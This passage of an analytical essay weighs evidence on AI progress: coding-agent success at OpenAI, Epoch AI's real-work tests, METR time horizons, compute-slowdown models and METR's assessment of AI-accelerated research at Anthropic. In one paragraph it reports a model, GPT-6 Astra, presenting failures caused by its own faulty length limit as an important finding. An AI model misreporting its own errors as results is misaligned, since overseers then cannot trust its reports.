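OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how well coding agents do the tasks the company's researchers give them. On tasks of two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Researchers still use the agents heavily, and some spend up to $23,000 a day on them.

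METR found a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for the best recent models. With a horizon that long, its formula predicts a success rate of roughly 90% on a three-hour task, about twice what OpenAI's researchers got.

The pace of improvement since March looks much closer to METR's. If the same formula applies, a rise from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of a fixed length means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold, or 1.8 doublings in seven or eight months. That is one doubling every four to four and a half months, only slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's figures therefore show a large gap between tests and real work, but no large difference in how fast the two are improving.

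This comparison is rough because the researchers gave the agents different tasks in the two periods. People tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. They may also learn what agents are good at and choose more suitable tasks, which has the opposite effect. Success rates differ so much between types of task that if a tenth of all delegated tasks changed from checking training runs to complex inference code, overall success would fall by more than five percentage points with no change in the models.

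### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own staff's work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) chose tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff then marked the results against a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

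In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' answers that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A person with Astra's coding ability would probably have recognised the mistake, but a program that checked only whether the experiment ran would have missed it.

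Epoch AI published a second round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the index evidently does not measure something that matters in this work. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

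A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because a task may have many requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 82 percent, it meets all 20 about 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent per requirement, it meets them all 36 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 67 percent of the time. If real tasks are at all like this, automation could stay near zero while scores rise steadily, and then increase quickly. Hong and colleagues have seen one case of this. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them also makes the published scores understate how much of the staff's work AI can do.

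In Kinniment and colleagues' November update, METR added its own judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Press accounts of the evaluation-design task are hard to reconcile. Faisal reported that no model met the required standard. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements are consistent only if a design can pass the bar without being useful.

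On either account, models are much weaker at designing evaluations than at METR's software tasks. The change over the year suggests progress, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a growth rate that could be compared with the doubling of time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check. Forecasters may therefore have to keep extrapolating from checkable tasks, even if they accept that other tasks matter more.

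### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and work discredits such extrapolations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted ECI benchmark scores into METR time horizons and compared them with the time horizons observed inside OpenAI and Google. Google's figures came with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used an 80 percent success rate, which is closer than 50 percent to what an employer would need.

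The benchmark horizons for the companies' own models were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario had also forecast horizons more than 100 times as long as the observed ones.

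Naam argues that benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, and that real work is messier, even in computer science. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no data from inside the companies when they built their models. Now that such data exists, he wants forecasts to start from that data. He also responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

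The highest ratios depend heavily on the choice of index. In September, 80,000 Hours put METR's measured 80% horizon at about three hours, a ninth of the 26.7 hours that Naam got by conversion. At three hours, the gap is 15-fold at OpenAI and 20-fold at Google. METR's longer tasks have since raised the estimate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the new 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is eight hours, and the gaps are 40-fold and 53-fold. So the ratios of 33 and 41 are reasonable, while those above 100 are largely a result of the conversion.

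Anthropic may be ahead on real work, given how much better Fable 5.2 did than GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's test. Despite that lead, Fable still failed every task by the standard for employees. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail than OpenAI, and he calls on it to publish more.

Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix, or that requires access the agent lacks. Suppose 15 percent of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. If success falls with length as it does on METR's tasks, the impossible tasks reduce the measured 80% horizon by four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20 percent of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent at any length above zero.

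OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon slightly above two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. If about 12% of the delegated tasks were impossible, that would explain the difference. But it is unclear from the figures whether these tasks were impossible for anyone or only for current models. If they were impossible only for current models, the short horizon is real, and anyone who delegates work to these agents has to check all of it.

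METR's statistical method may also account for part of the gap. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. If that estimate is right, correcting METR's figures would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Models would still be no better at real work than he says, but the gap would be due more to how METR calculates the 80% horizon than to the kind of task it uses.

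### A constant gap or a widening one

If real-work horizons stay a fixed fraction of benchmark horizons, both double at the same rate, and the gap only delays the date when real-work horizons reach a given length. The delay depends on the size of the gap and the doubling time.

| Benchmark horizon compared with real-work horizon | Doublings behind | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
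|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 times as long | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133 times as long | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

Even the largest of Naam's gaps for OpenAI, 33-fold, amounts to only about two years of progress at the recent rate. This is why *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues for a tenfold correction but still concludes that timelines move by no more than about a year. A forecaster who expects human-level machine intelligence in 2028 could accept the 33-fold gap and move the date to 2029 or 2030.

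Naam also makes a more damaging claim, that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's graph had predicted. If that continues, a fixed correction can't make the forecast accurate, because the benchmark trend gives the wrong rate as well as the wrong starting point.

One plausible cause is that reinforcement learning is much easier to use where a program can check the result, so developers may be improving models fastest on the kind of task that METR can score. Skills learned that way carry over to other work to some extent, but nobody has measured how much, and they could carry over less as training concentrates further on checkable problems.

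However, four months of one company's data are weak evidence of a lasting trend, and the 80% horizon is the measure most sensitive to which tasks people delegate. Suppose OpenAI's researchers delegated more ambitious tasks over those months, raising the share that no agent could do from 10 to 15 percent. That change alone would cut the measured 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2, enough to hide about four months of growth in the true horizon at METR's recent rate.

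The rise from 23 to 46 percent on longer tasks is less sensitive to this problem and covers more months, and it implies growth nearly as fast as METR's. Between Epoch AI's two rounds, Anthropic's best model went from 65 percent to 82, if the rounds are comparable, while OpenAI's stayed at 65. Together, these results slightly favour a large and roughly constant gap over one that is widening quickly. A company could provide better evidence by keeping a fixed set of its staff's real tasks, including some that people had failed, and giving the whole set to each new model.

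The speed at which horizons double matters more when a forecast starts from real work, because more doublings remain. Going from a 12-minute horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would finish month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in late 2029, about a year and a half later than METR's 40-hour horizon implies. If real-work horizons double half as fast, the date is late 2032, and if they double once a year, it is 2036.

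## Would the gains continue if compute grew more slowly?

AI companies used more compute every year while METR's time horizons were lengthening. If the extra compute caused much of the improvement, anyone who extends the trend in test results is assuming that compute will keep growing, even if they don't say so. A shortage of chips or money would then undermine forecasts based on benchmarks as well as those based on inputs.

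The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms on the computers they already have. If they can, progress would slow but continue at a good pace. If better algorithms also require more compute, both parts of effective compute, hardware and algorithmic efficiency, would grow more slowly.

### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that algorithms do depend on compute. Their model has two equations:

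Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the one researchers use to model self-improvement, except that research effort here consists only of E, the compute spent on experiments. The model includes neither human nor AI labour, so it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

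When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. It cannot stay higher, because improvements would then get harder to find faster than the compute for finding them increased. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Growth rates are measured on a log scale, so compute that quadruples each year grows twice as fast as compute that doubles. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

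Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite earlier work that puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With those values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, almost exactly METR's original trend. If compute grows twofold a year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

To estimate γ, they needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. If the model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. Correcting for the larger models having too little data for their size raised this to 95 percent, but the line still flattened slightly at the top.

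The same slope, γ, can be used to estimate algorithmic progress. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves that of A. The estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate based on error on text, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the data barely constrain it.

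### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown.

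They also tested two of their assumptions. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Letting γ fall as compute rises, as the flattening line suggests it might, matters much more, because it increases the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

Growth in compute had not slowed by November 2026, so METR's results from that month do not test the prediction about a slowdown. But horizons had begun to double almost twice as fast without a matching acceleration in training compute, although the two should move together under the model behind the prediction. If the one-off shift to reinforcement learning was the cause, horizons may track compute again from a higher starting point. At the recent rate, AI models would also reach the one-month horizon before the projected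 slowdown began.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. A company short of chips could raise the share for final runs from 10 to 50 percent, making its largest run five times bigger, which is one year's growth at the recent pace. But it could do this only once, and it would have little more than half as much compute left for experiments. Nobody knows how well extra researchers could make up for that. The paper cites only one attempt to measure it, and the result was inconclusive.

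Some algorithms may also be useful only to people with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent innovations from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of network design described below, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate savings. Ho and colleagues had estimated a far larger gain of 22,000 times.

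To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The rule for balancing data and parameters that Hoffmann and co-workers found in 2022 multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale. With smaller innovations included, the total is 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the balancing rule account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

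On this account, much of what researchers measured as steady algorithmic progress came from growing compute, which increased the benefit of two discoveries. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. If a company trained the same modern design every year with more compute, without inventing anything, its algorithms would seem to improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A steady historical rate therefore does not guarantee that today's models will get better without more compute.

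The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets were around a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and improvements in data. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 2024 study and found it negligible, but their data mixed many changes together. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size.

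Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large training runs but dispute what follows from this. They first describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then raise ability only until A reaches T. After that, ability stays at T², and even a very large number of AI researchers could not raise it without more chips.

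They then suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible and weakens any claim that algorithmic progress would stop, but it is untested, because compute at the leading companies has never stopped growing long enough to show how researchers would respond.

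### When compute growth might slow

The leading AI companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If that difference lasted, two companies with a combined 20 percent share would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

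#### Money

The supply of compute depends on a few very large companies that own data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their investment at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year to 2030. If chips' performance per dollar keeps rising at the recent rate, and chips take a constant share of this investment, the world's stock of AI compute will nearly triple in 2026 but grow only about 1.7-fold in 2029. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of that stock and their compute grows fourfold a year, they would need almost all of it by the end of 2028.

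Analysts have underestimated this spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But they have better reason to expect a limit eventually. Investment has been growing about 70 percent a year and the companies' cash from operations about 23 percent, which put investment on course to exceed cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Sustaining fourfold growth once the leading companies can no longer draw on other people's chips would be much harder to finance, because total investment would have to more than double every year from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly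 speeds up economic growth.

#### Construction, power and chips

Larger projects also take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a very large data centre takes up to three years, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes four or five. By that estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

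There is little sign of this delay so far. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies ordered much of this capacity years ago, so a slowdown in new projects would take time to show.

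In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the growth of training runs, followed by chip production. It thought runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in early 2029. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition is a newer obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

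Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A factory that a company commits to now would open in 2030 or 2031, so until then most extra chips must come from existing factories and those under construction. Chip rental prices were about 30 percent higher in spring 2026 than at the start of the year, which suggests demand is already growing faster than supply.

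Memory may also limit how fast compute grows. It makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The increase could reflect scarcity or designs that use more memory, and it doesn't show when a shortage would occur. But the memory that manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. A limit on memory would therefore still allow a very large AI workforce, if models were good enough to do the work.

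#### Data

More compute helps less if there is too little data to train on. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum essay, estimates that text may already be too scarce for the largest training runs possible with 2026 compute, and probably will be for those of 2028 to 2030. The essay adds that most published research assumed unlimited data, so a few years of research into using less might change this estimate. Reinforcement learning can also partly substitute for text, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design the problems used in it. Because reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers can be checked, a shortage of text might slow progress on other work while programming and mathematics continued to improve.

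### What the combinations imply

Most of these dates fall between 2027 and 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that spending on compute stops growing at the start of 2029. Hardware would still bring a 1.5-fold gain each year and algorithms a threefold gain, according to the figures of Genewein and colleagues, if progress in algorithms is independent of compute. If it depends on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the yearly gain from algorithms falls from threefold to 1.4-fold. The table starts from METR's results of November 2026 and shows when models would complete tasks that take people a working year, with 80 percent reliability.

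| From 2029 | Yearly growth in effective compute | If horizons double every 3.6 months until then | If every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 11 times | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Spending is flat, algorithms improve as before | 4.5 times | mid-2029 | early 2033 |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow down too | 2.1 times | end of 2029 | spring 2037 |

In the worst case, the slowdown causes a delay of less than a year at the recent doubling time, because models make most of the required progress before it begins, and almost six years at the old one. The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its depth. If spending stopped growing at the start of 2028, as the analysts' figures imply for the data-centre owners, the worst-case date at the recent doubling time would move from the end of 2029 to early 2032.

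Slower compute growth would delay a forecast based on real work more, since agents have further to go. Naam derived a 12-minute horizon for OpenAI's agents. If compute kept growing and that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in late 2030. If spending stopped growing in 2029 and algorithmic progress slowed with it, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2035.

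## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Forecasts of how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress usually leave out any help that AI gives AI researchers. Such help could make up for some of the missing compute, and it would be an early sign of recursive self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

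METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, for which METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, making 1.4 a poor guide to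 its own pace.

A year of data can't easily distinguish a faster pace from one large jump. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 13, the year's 28-point rise is about 1.9 times the normal one, even if the underlying pace has not changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained this way, with Claude Mythos as the jump, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

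METR's time horizons do not show such a large change. Capability on Epoch AI's index rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a pace 1.9 times as fast should have cut the doubling time from METR's January figure of 131 days to about 70, and a pace 1.4 times as fast to about 94. In November METR measured about 110. That fits the lower estimate better, but it doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because the figure covers several companies and may include models from before the speed-up.

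Anthropic's estimate of the speedup was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speedup.

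The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

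### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to 2^0.8. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 in place of 2 gives only 1.3.

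METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, which it used to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic did not choose the verdict. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different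 figure.

METR disclosed one conflict of interest. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### A mechanism measured with benchmarks

The claim that AI speeds up AI research is a mechanistic argument because it identifies a cause of progress, but the published measurement of the speed-up is a trend in benchmark scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further gains harder to measure. Doubts about benchmark forecasts therefore apply to this estimate too, and it does not provide fully independent support for those forecasts.

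The ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old one is still correct if ability at real work rises more slowly than the index, provided it always rises at the same fraction of the index's pace. The ratio is wrong only if the relationship between test scores and real work changed after October 2025. That could have happened if Anthropic focused its training more on tasks that a program can mark, since scores would then have risen faster than usefulness.

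Revenue offers a way to check for acceleration without relying on tests. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that frontier AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The combined rate would rise even if no company sped up, because OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases. Revenue therefore adds little support for a doubling of Anthropic's pace, although customers may take time to respond to better models.

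The cause of the speed-up affects how a forecaster should project the trend. Someone who only extrapolates scores would assume that the new pace continues, while someone who thinks AI caused most of the speed-up would expect the pace to keep rising as AI improves. One year of scores fits both assumptions, so the choice depends on whether AI caused most of the speed-up, the claim for which METR could publish the least evidence.

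### From faster coding to faster progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity. It has to be much larger than the resulting increase in overall progress.

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that AI makes them eight times as fast at coding but no faster at anything else. A project that used to take 100 hours would then take 50 hours of other work and 6.25 hours of coding. The labour uplift would be 100 divided by 56.25, or 1.78. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only 2.

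Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, as forecasters often assume, and compute stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the uplift. An uplift of 1.78 then makes algorithms improve 1.33 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and hardware improves no faster than before, overall progress is (1 + 1.33) / 2, or 1.17, times as fast, so coding eight times as fast speeds up AI progress by 17 percent.

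Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in the amount of code its engineers write, but cautions in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the example above, researchers finish 1.78 times as many projects and so write 1.78 times as much code. To write eight times as much, they would also have to write longer programs or take on coding they would once have considered not worth the time. That extra code may be useful, but probably less so per line.

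Cotra used METR's result to estimate the labour uplift. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress while compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, the labour uplift is the square of that number. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she estimated that the uplift was 4 to 9. The table follows the same steps, assuming that algorithms account for half of progress.

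| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |

Cotra thinks the present uplift may have to be even higher, perhaps tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce isn't growing any faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

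A tenfold uplift means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many researchers. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, the pace of algorithmic progress would triple if researchers worked nine times as fast, or if there were almost 40 times as many of them working at normal speed.

### Trials and surveys

Direct measurements have found much smaller effects. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. Tasks took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI, even though they believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025).

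This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved greatly. METR's later estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low, partly because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR (2026) also found that 30 to 50 percent of developers left out some tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks.

Surveys give higher figures. Participants in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and had tripled their speed. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, since people may use AI to do low-value tasks faster.

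The survey and the first trial can be roughly compared. Looking back, survey participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, programmers in the trial were taking 19 percent longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. If the two groups were similar, the survey answers were about 1.5 times too high. Correcting the twofold gain that participants reported for March 2026 by the same factor would reduce it to about 1.3. However, the groups were different people, and the trial measured speed rather than value.

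Self-reports by AI companies' staff have similar problems. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The twelvefold figure is also a self-report.

The uplifts in METR's trials and survey are well below the roughly sixfold uplift needed for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Some difference is expected because Anthropic's staff use unreleased models and METR collected its data before the best models of late 2026 appeared, but it is hard to say whether this explains the whole gap. The all-developer estimate requires only about a 2.6-fold uplift, which is much easier to reconcile with the survey.

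### Compute for experiments

Researchers may still have to wait for experiments to run, however productive they become. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much faster progress would be if thinking became abundant. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant thinking would not speed up progress enormously.

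How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour and compute start out equally important, the usual formula is:

pace of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches the square-root rule as σ approaches 1. A lower σ means labour is a poorer substitute for compute. The table shows how algorithmic progress changes when labour increases but compute for experiments does not.

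| Elasticity σ | Pace with a tenfold labour uplift | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |

If the elasticity σ is 0.5, AI could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, while at 0.8 it could increase the pace up to sixteenfold. Researchers have not measured σ well enough to choose between these values.

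METR's result provides some indirect evidence about how well labour substitutes for compute. A 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, which is impossible at an elasticity of 0.5. If METR is right about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, labour must be a fairly good substitute. The lower figure of 1.3 doesn't imply this, because it requires algorithms to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which a fourfold labour uplift would achieve even at an elasticity of 0.5.

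This inference assumes that compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast, but METR ruled out unusually fast growth only in training compute. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached a conclusion. If capabilities research had been getting a larger share, extra experiments might explain part of the speed-up.

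AI may also help researchers learn more from the compute they have, for example by finding bugs before an experiment starts or by designing a smaller experiment that answers the same question. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to doubt that compute will soon become a limit, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot examine the reasoning.

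### The AI Futures Model

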